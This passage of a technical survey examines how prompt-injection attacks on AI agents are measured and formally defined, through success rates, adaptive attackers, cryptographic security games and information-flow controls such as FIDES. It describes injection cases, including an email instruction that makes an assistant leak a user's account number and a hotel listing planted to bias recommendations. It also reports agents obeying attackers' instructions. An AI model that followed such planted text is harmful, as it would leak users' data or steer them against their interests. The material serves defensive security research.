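An agent often follows an attacker's instructions but fails to complete the attack. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites WASP, a web-agent benchmark in which attacks diverted the agents in 17–86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. One AgentDojo injection task requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. This attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often did only one of the two.

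*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports two rates. The strict rate counts only completed attacks, while the relaxed rate also counts calls to the right tool with wrong or missing arguments. The strict rate better measures the harm an agent would do today. The relaxed rate is probably a better guide to what will happen when the agent is given a more capable model, which may make the same call correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

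An attack can also fail because the agent is cautious in general, not because it resists the attack. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with its default prompt, but its traces showed that it often put off financial actions when the details were unclear. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Li and colleagues added a similar instruction in AgentDyn. Such instructions make hijacking easier to detect, but they also remove a safeguard, because an agent that asks Alice before sending her account number gives her a chance to say no.

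The blocked request in the third row is a success if the tester is evaluating the model, which the stranger has hijacked, but not if the tester is evaluating the whole system. *LivePI* (2026) records separately whether an attack influenced the run and whether it achieved its goal, and has labels for partial and blocked attacks. The forbidden-action checks in *Mind the GAP* counted attempts even when the software blocked them. Zheng and colleagues' 77.3% reduction applies to an agent and its guard together, and without the guard the agent would be as easy to hijack as before.

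Every test in the table counts the fourth row as an attack, although it isn't one, because none of the tests considers what Alice authorised. Matching tools is especially unreliable here, because in 17% of the original AgentDojo cases the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's. An agent that did exactly what the user wanted could therefore satisfy $T^e \subseteq \mathrm{tools}(\tau)$. A tester can partly correct for this by measuring how often the condition holds without an attack and subtracting that rate, which is the idea behind adversarial advantage in security games.

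Harm can also fall outside the recorded state. Suppose a hotel plants text in its listing that makes the assistant recommend it. The assistant books nothing and changes no files, so the state comparison returns 0, but Alice may choose a worse hotel because of the reply. In a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), an attack had to cause the harmful action and also satisfy conditions on the final reply, such as concealing what had happened. The first row would meet both requirements, since Alice's summary does not mention the leak.

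### What a success rate says about repeated attempts

Two papers that report an "attack success rate" may measure different things. Shahriar and colleagues found one metric that counts a success when a malicious record enters an agent's memory, even if the agent never acts on it, and another that counts a success when any of several prompts works. They conclude that practitioners often cannot rank two defences without running both again.

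Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success each time, independently of earlier attempts. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The expected number of successes is one, but there is a 37% chance of none. An attacker who needs only one success can therefore do well with an attack that nearly always fails, if failed attempts take few resources and nobody notices them.

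The same 1% could also arise if the attack always works in one case out of a hundred and never works in the other 99. Repeating the attack would then leave the success rate at 1%, even after 100 attempts per case. The average success rate on a single attempt is the same in both situations, so testers have to repeat the attack on each case to distinguish them.

Real agents usually fall in between, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

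Hofer and colleagues report that their automated attack had a success rate of about 5% against GPT-5, and that it succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of tasks. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, four attempts would succeed at least once on at most 20% of tasks, whether or not the attempts were independent. Unless rounding explains the difference, attempts must have been counted differently for the two figures.

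An observed success rate of zero also doesn't rule out a low true rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 0% success rate across 129 browser scenarios. If these scenarios were independent samples from a larger set, with one attempt each, we could be 95% confident only that the true rate for that set was below about 2.3%. AgentDojo's 949 cases provide less information than 949 independent cases would, because they combine the same 97 user tasks with a limited number of attacker goals.

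### Why fixed attacks do not bound an adaptive attacker

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds against an agent, and suppose a benchmark contains the fixed attacks $a_1, \ldots, a_m$. For any class $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks that includes them,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(a_i) \;\le\; \max_{i}\, p(a_i) \;\le\; \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} p(a).$$

The average success rate that a benchmark typically reports is a lower bound on what the best attacker in the class could achieve, whereas a defender needs an upper bound. If nine attacks never work and a tenth always does, the average is 10%, but an attacker who finds the tenth will always succeed.

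An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own defence this way in AgentDojo's Slack environment. The standard attacks succeeded 0% of the time. They then added attacks that disguised the instruction as harmless information, and had a language model revise each failed attack up to ten times. Together these succeeded in 30% of cases against the same agent and defence.

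*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports a similar gap across several defences for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive ones ran on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. Some of the gap may come from this choice of cases.

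Fixed attacks also become less informative over time. Li and colleagues think that many newer models have probably seen AgentDojo's standard attack in training. If so, a low success rate may show that a model recognises the attack's wording, but not how it would respond to different wording.

Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed attempts provide no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, they would suggest a success rate below about 0.05% for similar attempts by similar people, but they would put no limit on $p(a)$ for an attack that none of those people had thought of.

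## Security games for agents

Cryptographers also have to make claims about attacks that nobody has thought of yet. They usually do this by defining a game between an adversary, who attacks a system, and a challenger, who runs the system according to fixed rules. The definition specifies what the adversary may do, which event counts as a win and how often that event would happen anyway. The system is secure if no permitted adversary can win much more often than that.

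### How a game defines security

Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, a tutorial on the method, gives the example of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. The game has four steps:

1. The challenger creates both keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
3. The challenger flips a coin to get $b = 0$ or $b = 1$, encrypts $m_b$ and hands over the result.
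4. The adversary guesses which message it was. Call the guess $\hat{b}$.

An adversary who guesses at random wins half the time, so the adversary's advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[b = \hat{b}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

An adversary who guesses correctly 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The encryption is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, meaning that as a security parameter such as key length increases, the advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in that parameter.

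This definition limits the adversary's computing time but not its strategy. It therefore puts an upper bound on the success of every efficient attack, which a benchmark of fixed attacks cannot do. To prove such a bound, cryptographers normally must assume that some mathematical problem is hard. For example, Shoup shows that anyone who could win the game against the ElGamal scheme could also solve a particular problem about powers in a group, so the scheme is secure if that problem is hard.

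It is unclear what could replace the hard problem in a proof about agents. Christodorescu and colleagues think that building provable defences on a probabilistic component may be impossible, partly because nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. A game can still be useful without a proof, because researchers must specify the attacker's powers, the winning event and the baseline to define it.

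### Three games with paired runs

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) considers an attacker who can write what an agent retrieves or its tools return, but cannot change the user's request, the system prompt or the scoring program. It defines security as intent-to-execution noninterference, which adapts the older idea that changing one input should not affect a protected output.

Let $o_1$ be content chosen by the attacker and $o_0$ a harmless version. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be what the agent produces after reading each, with the same instructions from the user and developer. $\mathrm{Bad}(Y) = 1$ means that the output breaks the policy, and $L(o)$ is the part of the content that the policy allows to influence the agent. The agent meets the definition if, for every efficient attacker,

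$$\left|\Pr[\mathrm{Bad}(Y_1) = 1] - \Pr[\mathrm{Bad}(Y_0) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{whenever}\quad L(o_1) = L(o_0).$$

In Alice's case, $o_0$ could be an email with some news and $o_1$ the same email with the stranger's instruction added. The summary may depend on the news, but the instruction should not make a leak more likely.

Whether an agent passes depends heavily on how $L$ is defined. Alpay and Alpay's example of permitted information is the contents of a document that the user may summarise. If this meant the whole text, $L(o_1) = L(o_0)$ would hold only when the two emails were identical, and every agent would pass. $L$ therefore has to include the news but exclude the instruction. This is easy in a benchmark, where the designers added the instruction themselves, but much harder for an ordinary email.

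The definition also covers only influence, not safety in general, so an agent that emailed its company's customer list to outsiders every day, regardless of what it read, would satisfy it.

The benchmark has three games:

- In the instruction-integrity game, the user asks for a one-sentence summary of a document. The hostile version has a footer telling the model to output a marker, which is an arbitrary string. The attacker wins if the marker appears in the response.
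- In the retrieval-confidentiality game, the user asks about one customer's records, but the retrieved text also includes a secret belonging to another customer. The attacker wins if the secret appears in the response.
- In the tool-integrity game, the model may use one tool, and a tool result tells it to use a forbidden one. The attacker wins if the response selects the forbidden action.

Each hostile input is paired with a harmless one that has the same request and the same permitted content. Formally, the challenger flips a coin to choose between them, but unlike in the encryption game, the attacker doesn't have to guess the result. The experiments run both versions and subtract one violation rate from the other.

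Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent selects a forbidden tool in 20 of 50 hostile runs and 5 of the 50 harmless partners. Its estimated advantage is

$$\frac{20}{50} - \frac{5}{50} = 0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30.$$

The attack success rate alone would be 40%, but the agent would probably have selected the tool in about 10% of runs without an attack. If it had selected the tool in 20 runs with the attack and 20 without, the advantage would be zero. The agent would still be dangerous, but not because of the hostile content.

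### Markers in the output

The attacker wins the first game if the response contains the marker, so this game still tests text. The winning condition is $J(x, y) = 1$, where the judge $J$ only searches $y$ for the marker. The attacker would therefore win even if the model did not follow the instruction and quoted the marker only to warn the user about the footer.

The tool game is closer to testing actions, but the model never calls a tool. It only writes the name of an action, and the scoring program searches for that name.

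Alpay and Alpay call the markers "one observable instantiation of the games" and do not claim to measure security in full. In their view, a violation shows that an agent is insecure in that game, but an agent with no violations may still be insecure, because it could paraphrase a secret or describe a forbidden action without using the marker.

They tested six defences on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, in 576 runs. Half of these were harmless controls, none of which produced a violation, so every advantage equalled the attack success rate. The published rates correspond to the following numbers of violations in 16 hostile runs:

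| Defence | Instruction game | Retrieval game | Tool game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Markers around untrusted text, with a warning | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removal of other customers' records | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removal of forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Combination | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The undefended models never produced the marker in the instruction game, so the game could not show that any defence helped. Marking the untrusted text seems to have made leaks more common in the retrieval game, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

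The benchmark also records channel closure, which is whether a defence removed the marker or forbidden tool name before the model read it. The combined defence removed it every time, while marking the text never removed it. This matters because a program can check that a string is gone, whereas a low violation rate with the channel open depends on the model's behaviour. But the combined defence deletes strings that look like the benchmark's secrets, so it might not recognise Alice's account number.

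Alpay and Alpay use channel closure to bound the risk of an executed action. Let $q$ be the probability that the channel stays open, $p_{\text{open}}$ the probability of a violation if it does, and $\delta$ the most often that the model invents the forbidden action when the channel is closed. If a validator checks each proposed action and misses at most a share $r$ of violations, then

$$\text{risk} \le r\,\big(q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1 - q)\,\delta\big).$$

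With invented values of $q = 0.2$, $p_{\text{open}} = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, the bound is about 1.1%. The experiments did not include a validator, so they provide no estimate of $r$. Estimating $r$ from old attacks would also be unsafe, since a new attacker may look for actions that the validator misses.

The definition also covers every efficient attacker, whereas each attack in the experiments made a single fixed change to what the model read. Alpay and Alpay exclude attackers who adapt over several turns. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested attackers that could read an agent's earlier responses and try again in a fresh session. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first round counted, and 7.9–16.8% over 15 rounds. A constant 1% chance per round would give about 14% over 15 rounds, so these figures alone don't show how much of the increase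 came from adaptation. Three attacking models together also found 1.7–2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they had three times as many attempts.

Alpay and Alpay also describe their definition as a comparison between a real agent and an ideal agent that receives the user's instructions and the permitted information but never the hostile commands. The ideal agent resembles Dongol's reference agent. In the benchmark, the ideal agent never commits a violation, so the comparison reduces to the real agent's violation rate.

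### The AIOracle framework

Villa, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, define a much broader game. It applies to what they call an AIOracle, which can be a chatbot, a classifier or an agent. An AIOracle has a learning phase and an inference phase. Learning takes place in one or more rounds, each of which draws data from the available sources and updates the model. Inference then produces

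$$\mathit{result} = \mathrm{INFER}(\mathit{prompt}, \mathit{context}, \mathit{model}).$$

For an agent, the result of an inference may be a program. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of unread emails, and the first inference returns a short program that fetches the emails and calls the model again to summarise them. The second inference should produce the summary without treating anything in the emails as an instruction.

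A predicate $\varphi(\mathit{prompt}, \mathit{context}, \mathit{result})$ returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless. An attacker can have any combination of four powers:

- seeing the trained model
- altering the data in chosen rounds of learning
- writing the context at inference
- querying the model as a black box

The attacker also chooses the prompt, so one framework can cover a user attempting a jailbreak, someone who poisons training data and a stranger who plants text in an email. But because the attacker writes the user's request too, the game gives the stranger more control than the person who wrote to Alice had. An agent that passes is therefore also secure against the person who wrote to Alice, but an agent that fails might do so only on requests that Alice would never make.

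The framework has two games. In the completeness game, an efficient algorithm picks a prompt and context without access to the model. The system is $p$-complete if the result satisfies $\varphi$ with probability at least $p$, whichever algorithm does the picking. In the security game, the attacker uses the allowed powers, chooses the prompt and context, and wins if the result fails $\varphi$. A separate check excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. The advantage is

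$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{the attacker wins}] - (1 - p).$$

The completeness game is meant to describe normal operation, but its algorithm can choose any context, including a hostile email. Villa and colleagues note that this game is equivalent to a security game in which the attacker can only write the context. Someone who plants text without seeing or querying the model can therefore never have a positive advantage, because the baseline $1 - p$ already includes any failures this attacker causes.

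Suppose an agent obeys a certain hostile email half the time. Then $p$ is at most 0.5, and an attacker with full access who succeeds 60% of the time has an advantage of at most 0.1. An advantage this small makes the agent look fairly secure, so anyone reporting the advantage should also report $p$.

### Splitting the predicate

Developers often use one model to write an answer and another to check it. Villa and colleagues analyse this arrangement by splitting the predicate into two conditions, $\varphi = \varphi_1 \land \varphi_2$. For example, $\varphi_1$ could require a harmless result and $\varphi_2$ a helpful one. A "creative" AIOracle proposes a result that should satisfy $\varphi_2$, and a "boring" one accepts or rejects it according to $\varphi_1$. If the boring one rejects the result, the system returns nothing.

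Their theorem says that if both parts are complete and secure, so is the combination. If the boring part is $p_1$-complete and the creative part $p_2$-complete, the combination is $p$-complete with

$$p \ge p_1 + p_2 - 1.$$

The proof is only a sketch, and it seems to overlook correct rejections. If the creative part always gives helpful but harmful answers and the boring part correctly rejects all of them, each does its job perfectly, so $p_1 = p_2 = 1$ and the theorem implies $p = 1$. But the combined system never returns anything. The bound would hold if $\varphi$ counted an empty result as valid, but then a system that refused everything would be perfectly complete.

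A weaker version does hold. If the system returns a non-empty result that fails $\varphi$, at least one of the two parts made a mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the boring part makes mistakes 2% of the time and the creative part 5%, and that an attacker can raise these rates by 2 and 10 percentage points. The system then returns a bad result at most 7% of the time without an attack and at most 19% with one.

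These error rates add, whereas the validator in *AgentSecBench* multiplies the risk by $r$ because it checks for the same violation that the model might commit. The boring part checks only $\varphi_1$, so it provides no protection if the creative part fails $\varphi_2$.

### A predicate nobody can compute

Villa and colleagues state that $\varphi$ is "not implementable". They argue that no algorithm can define correctness and usefulness for a general-purpose system. For example, an assistant asked about someone's next meeting could reply that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Harm is just as hard to define, and people disagree about it. In the framework, the system's designer chooses $\varphi$, so a developer who wanted a model to give biased answers could count those answers as valid.

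As a result, nobody can determine for certain who won the general game. In the encryption game, the challenger only has to compare two bits. Here, researchers would need a person or another model to judge whether a result satisfies $\varphi$, and that judge's mistakes would affect their estimate of $p$. The ideal standard in Chouldechova and colleagues' threat model for jailbreaks has the same problem.

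The theorem about splitting $\varphi$ also makes the guarantee conditional, because it reduces the security of a whole system to the security of its parts, much as Shoup reduces the security of ElGamal to a hard problem. But the parts are themselves AI systems, and the framework gives no independent reason to think they are secure.

A predicate can be useful in a definition even if nobody can compute it. Villa and colleagues point out that if harm were computable, the program that computed it would be a perfect filter. A definition that required a computable predicate would therefore exclude the hard cases. For a narrow rule, such as never sending an account number to an unapproved website, a program can often check for violations, and the framework then gives a testable claim about that rule.

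The framework also treats confidentiality as a condition in $\varphi$. Villa and colleagues take this approach partly because of a conflict they found between usefulness and a strict standard of privacy for training data. For a classifier trained on $n$ pictures of cats and dogs, with a privacy advantage of at most $\varepsilon$, they show that

$$p \le \tfrac{1}{2} + n\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the classifier does little better than guessing. But with a million pictures and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the bound is 1.5, which rules out nothing. The conflict therefore arises only under extremely strict privacy.

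Treating confidentiality as part of $\varphi$ can miss indirect leaks that appear only when someone compares runs with different secrets, because $\varphi$ applies to one result at a time.

### Taking turns within a run

In both frameworks, the attacker chooses the hostile content before the agent responds to it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, let the attacker respond during the run. They describe an attack as a Markov game, a model from reinforcement learning in which players take turns and the next state depends only on the current state and the latest move. A run goes like this:

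1. The agent writes a message or tool call, based on the history it can see.
2. The program runs any tool call. If the result contains an unused injection site, meaning a place the attacker can write to, the attacker writes text there.
3. The agent reads the result and continues until it finishes or exhausts its budget.
4. Two programs check the tool calls or the final state. One decides whether the attack succeeded ($I_{\text{atk}} = 1$) and the other whether the agent completed the user's task ($I_{\text{task}} = 1$).

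The state includes the tools' data, both players' histories, the unused sites and the remaining budget. The game is partially observable because neither player sees the whole state. The attacker can read the agent's public messages and tool calls, but not its system prompt or private reasoning.

The game is also general-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. A failed attack earns the attacker the same payoff whether or not the agent completes the task, but the agent's payoff differs:

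$$R_D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attack fails and the agent completes the task,}\\ -0.2 & \text{if the attack fails and the agent does not complete the task,}\\ -1 & \text{if the attack succeeds.}\end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues show that the agent's average payoff is $1.2\,U - 0.8\,V - 0.2$, where $U$ is the rate of safe task completion and $V$ is the attack success rate. The average payoff therefore stays the same if $V$ rises by three percentage points and $U$ rises by two. This payoff may be a sensible training target, but a security definition with a fixed limit on the attacker's success would not allow $V$ to rise past that limit, however much $U$ improved.

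Letting the attacker watch the run cannot reduce the best possible success rate, because the attacker can always ignore what it sees. Against an undefended model, with up to three injections per run, one trained attacker succeeded 29.57% of the time without records of the current run or earlier attempts, and 38.75% of the time with both.

The researchers then trained an attacker and an agent against each other, and trained the agent further on safe runs by stronger models. Attack success fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, while safe task completion rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. These are good results for a nine-billion-parameter model, but they do not establish a bound on every attacker. When four earlier attackers had two attempts each, the share of cases with at least one success rose from 0.25% after the first attempt to 4.97% after all eight. The trained attackers also began from the same base model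 as the agent, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find other weaknesses.

In some ways, these attackers had an unrealistically easy task. They received the exact tool call to cause and learned after each attempt whether the agent had made it. The stranger who emailed Alice would know which call to aim for, but could not see her assistant's other tool calls.

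### What each game captures

| | Alpay and Alpay | Villa and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's moves | One planted text per run | Training data, context and prompt, depending on the powers allowed | New text at each site the agent reaches |
| Winning event | A marker or forbidden action in the response | A result that fails $\varphi$ | A tool call or final state that meets the attacker's goal |
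| Baseline | The same task without the hostile content | The failure rate allowed by completeness, $1 - p$ | None |
| Can a program decide who won? | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Main omissions | Executed actions and adaptive attackers | Changes in the environment and attacks that adapt during a run | Effects on later sessions and attackers unlike those tested |

The retrieval game in *AgentSecBench* does not quite fit Alice's case, because her account number comes from a legitimate lookup and the assistant sends it out in a web address. The general definition of noninterference fits if $Y$ includes the assistant's tool calls and $\mathrm{Bad}$ covers sending the number to the stranger. In the AIOracle framework, the tool call should fail $\varphi$, but someone has to judge that it does. The check in the Markov game could look for the request directly.

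The Markov game can also represent a stranger who changes a web page partway through a run. If the assistant leaks nothing on its first visit, the run continues and the stranger gets another move. A test with one fixed email would record a failed attack instead.

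## Information flow and noninterference

In Willison's lethal trifecta, information flows through an agent from private data (the source) to a tool that communicates with the outside (the sink). Untrusted content supplies the instruction that connects them. Willison gives the example of a single GitHub tool that an agent could use to read public reports that an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish a proposed change containing some of that code.

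The trifecta is a coarse condition because it only describes what an agent can do. An assistant might have all three capabilities for years without combining them. Willison advises people who mix tools from different sources to avoid the combination entirely, but that would rule out many ordinary email assistants. Information flow researchers study the narrower question of whether data from a particular source reached a particular sink or influenced what the agent did there.

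### Labels

One way to track information flow is to attach labels to data and update them as the agent works. Costa and colleagues use a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data, and an integrity label, which is $T$ for data from trusted sources and $U$ for everything else. *SPA* (2026), another design for protected agents, takes the confidentiality rule from the Bell–LaPadula model of the 1970s, in which sensitive data must not flow to a destination that lacks permission to receive it.

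When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result's label carries the restrictions of both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) writes this as $\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$, where $\ell$ denotes a label, $z$ is derived from $x$ and $y$, and $\sqcup$ is called the join. Only people permitted to read both inputs may read the result, and its integrity label is trusted only if both inputs are trusted.

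Suppose only Alice may read her account number, which comes from her bank's trusted records. The email is untrusted, and both Alice and the stranger may read it. Anything the assistant derives from both has the label

$$(T, \{\text{Alice}\}) \sqcup (U, \{\text{Alice}, \text{stranger}\}) = (U, \{\text{Alice}\}).$$

Only Alice may read the result, and the assistant should not base important actions on it.

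### Noninterference

Labels are a mechanism, so we need to define separately what they should achieve. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, computer scientists at the research institute SRI, proposed an influential definition in 1982. As SRI summarises it, one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of the first part's actions can influence the information the second later receives.

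To state this for users, let $w$ be a sequence of commands and $w_{-G}$ the same sequence without the commands from a group $G$. Let $\mathrm{view}_v(w)$ be what user $v$ sees after the commands in $w$. The group $G$ does not interfere with $v$ if, for every $w$,

$$\mathrm{view}_v(w) = \mathrm{view}_v(w_{-G}).$$

For programs, varying a secret is often easier than deleting commands. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) gives a simple version of noninterference, in which any two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same observable output.

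The earlier example of an assistant that fetches one of two pages from the stranger's website, depending on whether Alice's account number is odd or even, breaks this rule:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request and the stranger's email | Same | Same |
| Last digit of the account number | 4 | 7 |
| What the stranger sees | A request for page A | A request for page B |

The public inputs are the same but the observable output differs, so the two runs together violate noninterference.

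Noninterference can also be defined for integrity. If Alice's request stays the same and the untrusted email varies, the assistant's protected actions must not change. *AgentSecBench* gives a related but looser definition that compares how often violations occur.

### How FIDES tracks labels

Costa and colleagues call their system FIDES. It adds labels to the usual agent loop:

1. The program labels the user's request as trusted and public, unless the developer chooses otherwise.
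2. When a tool returns a result, the program joins the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. The result gets the combined label.
3. When the program queries the model, it joins the labels of everything the model reads and attaches the combined label to the answer. This is cautious, but it is hard to tell which parts of the input influenced a language model.
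4. If the answer is a tool call, a policy checks its labels before the program runs it.

There are two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy concerns calls that send data somewhere. If $S$ is the set of people who may read the data and $R$ the set of people who can read the channel, it requires

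$$R \subseteq S.$$

In Alice's case, the model has read both the account number and the email, so its request to the stranger's website has the label $(U, \{\text{Alice}\})$. Either policy would block the request, even if the attack in the email goes undetected. But both policies would also block a request for a harmless page on the same website, because every argument the model writes inherits the label of the whole history.

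A developer can require both policies or accept a call that satisfies either one. In the second case, the agent may send data to someone not on the data's list of readers, provided nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line system for agents, describes this as robust declassification. This rule would let Alice send her account number to a new landlord, as long as the assistant had not read the stranger's email first.

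In a basic agent, reading one untrusted email restricts everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES avoids some of these restrictions by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the main model only the variables' names. The main model can then have the program forward a variable's contents without reading them itself. If the task needs a summary, a second model with no tools reads the variable and writes the summary into another variable. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023.

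The choice of action can then remain trusted even though the message is not. This protects the agent's actions more than its written output, because an email could still cause the second model to produce an empty or misleading summary.

### What tracking can guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take the tool calls from one run and treat them as a fixed procedure $\rho$ that turns a starting datastore into a final one. Write $d_1 =_L d_2$ if two datastores contain the same public data, whatever secrets they hold. Explicit secrecy requires, for every run,

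$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(d_1) =_L \rho(d_2).$$

A procedure that copies Alice's private calendar to a public page violates noninterference, because changing the calendar changes the page. The same system can enforce integrity policies, which use the labels on each call, and safety policies, which use the trace, such as Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file.

Explicit secrecy does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose a tool with no arguments refreshes a public status page. If the agent calls it only when Alice's diary mentions a medical appointment, anyone who sees the refresh learns something about her diary. The confidentiality policy has no argument to check, and the integrity policy doesn't help because the diary is trusted. The model also excludes leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

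The formal property is weaker than FIDES's label tracking in one respect. The procedure $\rho$ includes the arguments that the model wrote in the original run. If the model copied Alice's account number into a web address, replaying that call with a different number in the datastore would still send the original number. Taken literally, the definition therefore permits this leak, although FIDES would block it because the address inherits the number's label.

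The result also assumes that the language model is deterministic, which most deployed models are not.

### Why full noninterference is too strict

Enforcing full noninterference would prevent these indirect leaks, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. Once an agent had called a tool that may read secret data, it could essentially no longer call any tool that may change public data. They also distinguish two kinds of task in order to compare agent designs, and the same distinction helps to show how much useful work noninterference would rule out. Let $\mathrm{Sol}_t(d)$ be the set of action sequences, ending in a reply, that complete task $t$ from datastore $d$. The task is data-independent if one sequence works for every starting datastore in the set $D$ that the task allows:

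$$\bigcap_{d \in D} \mathrm{Sol}_t(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

Forwarding the latest three emails to a colleague is data-independent if the agent can pass them along in variables. Completing today's items on a to-do list is data-dependent, because items such as "pay the electricity bill" and "book a table for Friday" need different tools, and the agent cannot choose the right tool without knowing what the item is.

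An agent that took the same actions for every list would satisfy noninterference but fail the task. If Alice's colleagues can add items, the list is untrusted, and the integrity version forbids the agent from letting it determine any protected action. Even if Alice wrote every item herself, the confidentiality version forbids the agent from booking her table, because the restaurant would see a request that depends on her private list. Noninterference has no exception for disclosures that Alice wants.

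FIDES partly solves this by letting the second model return a yes or no, or choose from a fixed list. A policy may allow the main model to act on this answer even though it came from untrusted data. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to create a calendar event if one of her emails requests a meeting. The main model receives only the yes or no, and the details stay in a variable. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which leaves little room for a hostile instruction. But an attacker can still control the answer and put a false meeting in Alice's calendar.

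A fixed list of options is less useful when the task is to follow a document. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation or release some sensitive information, and that conservative flow rules can prevent both. A person can approve such cases, but frequent approval requests would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

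### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The attack they used assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. Without policy checks, they counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES after reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand. With policy checks, they counted none against either agent.

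The checks alone were therefore enough to stop the attacks, and the main benefit of FIDES's variables was to let the agent complete more tasks under those checks. These are the completion rates without an attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks, GPT-4o | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
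| FIDES, with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| FIDES, with checks, o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

With its policy checks on, FIDES with o1, a reasoning model, completed about 61% of tasks, compared with about 84% for an unprotected basic agent using the same model. The paper highlights a smaller gap, with FIDES completing only 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent, but that result is with the checks off, when FIDES offers no guarantee.

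Some of this loss was intentional. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, and several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. The tested version also left out the restricted answers, such as yes or no, so the experiment does not show how much they would help.

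The result of zero successful attacks depends on "suitable" labels and policies. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, but nobody has a list of targeted fields for a real mailbox. The count also leaves out attacks that they excluded after manual review, such as one that only made the agent praise a hotel. These exclusions are reasonable, but they mean that the result covers only the attacks the policies were designed to stop, and a user might object to others.

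### PACE and a probabilistic yardstick

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use noninterference as a standard for comparison and do not claim to achieve it. Their attacker can write tool descriptions, reusable instructions called skills, and other untrusted text that the agent reads, and can adapt after each attempt. An attack succeeds if it causes an irreversible effect that the user did not request, or discloses a secret. This condition considers both authority and irreversibility, but it leaves out reversible changes that the user did not request.

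Their yardstick allows for randomness. Let $E_s$ be the probability distribution of everything that leaves the system when the secret is $s$. For every context and every pair of secrets $s_0$ and $s_1$, probabilistic noninterference requires

$$d_{TV}(E_{s_0}, E_{s_1}) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If an assistant fetched page A 60% of the time with one account number and 50% with another, the distance would be at least 0.1. An assistant that leaks the secret in encoded or paraphrased form still violates this definition, because the definition compares the exact outputs. The definition is also very strict, since the reply to the user counts as output. An assistant that told Alice her own account number would violate it.

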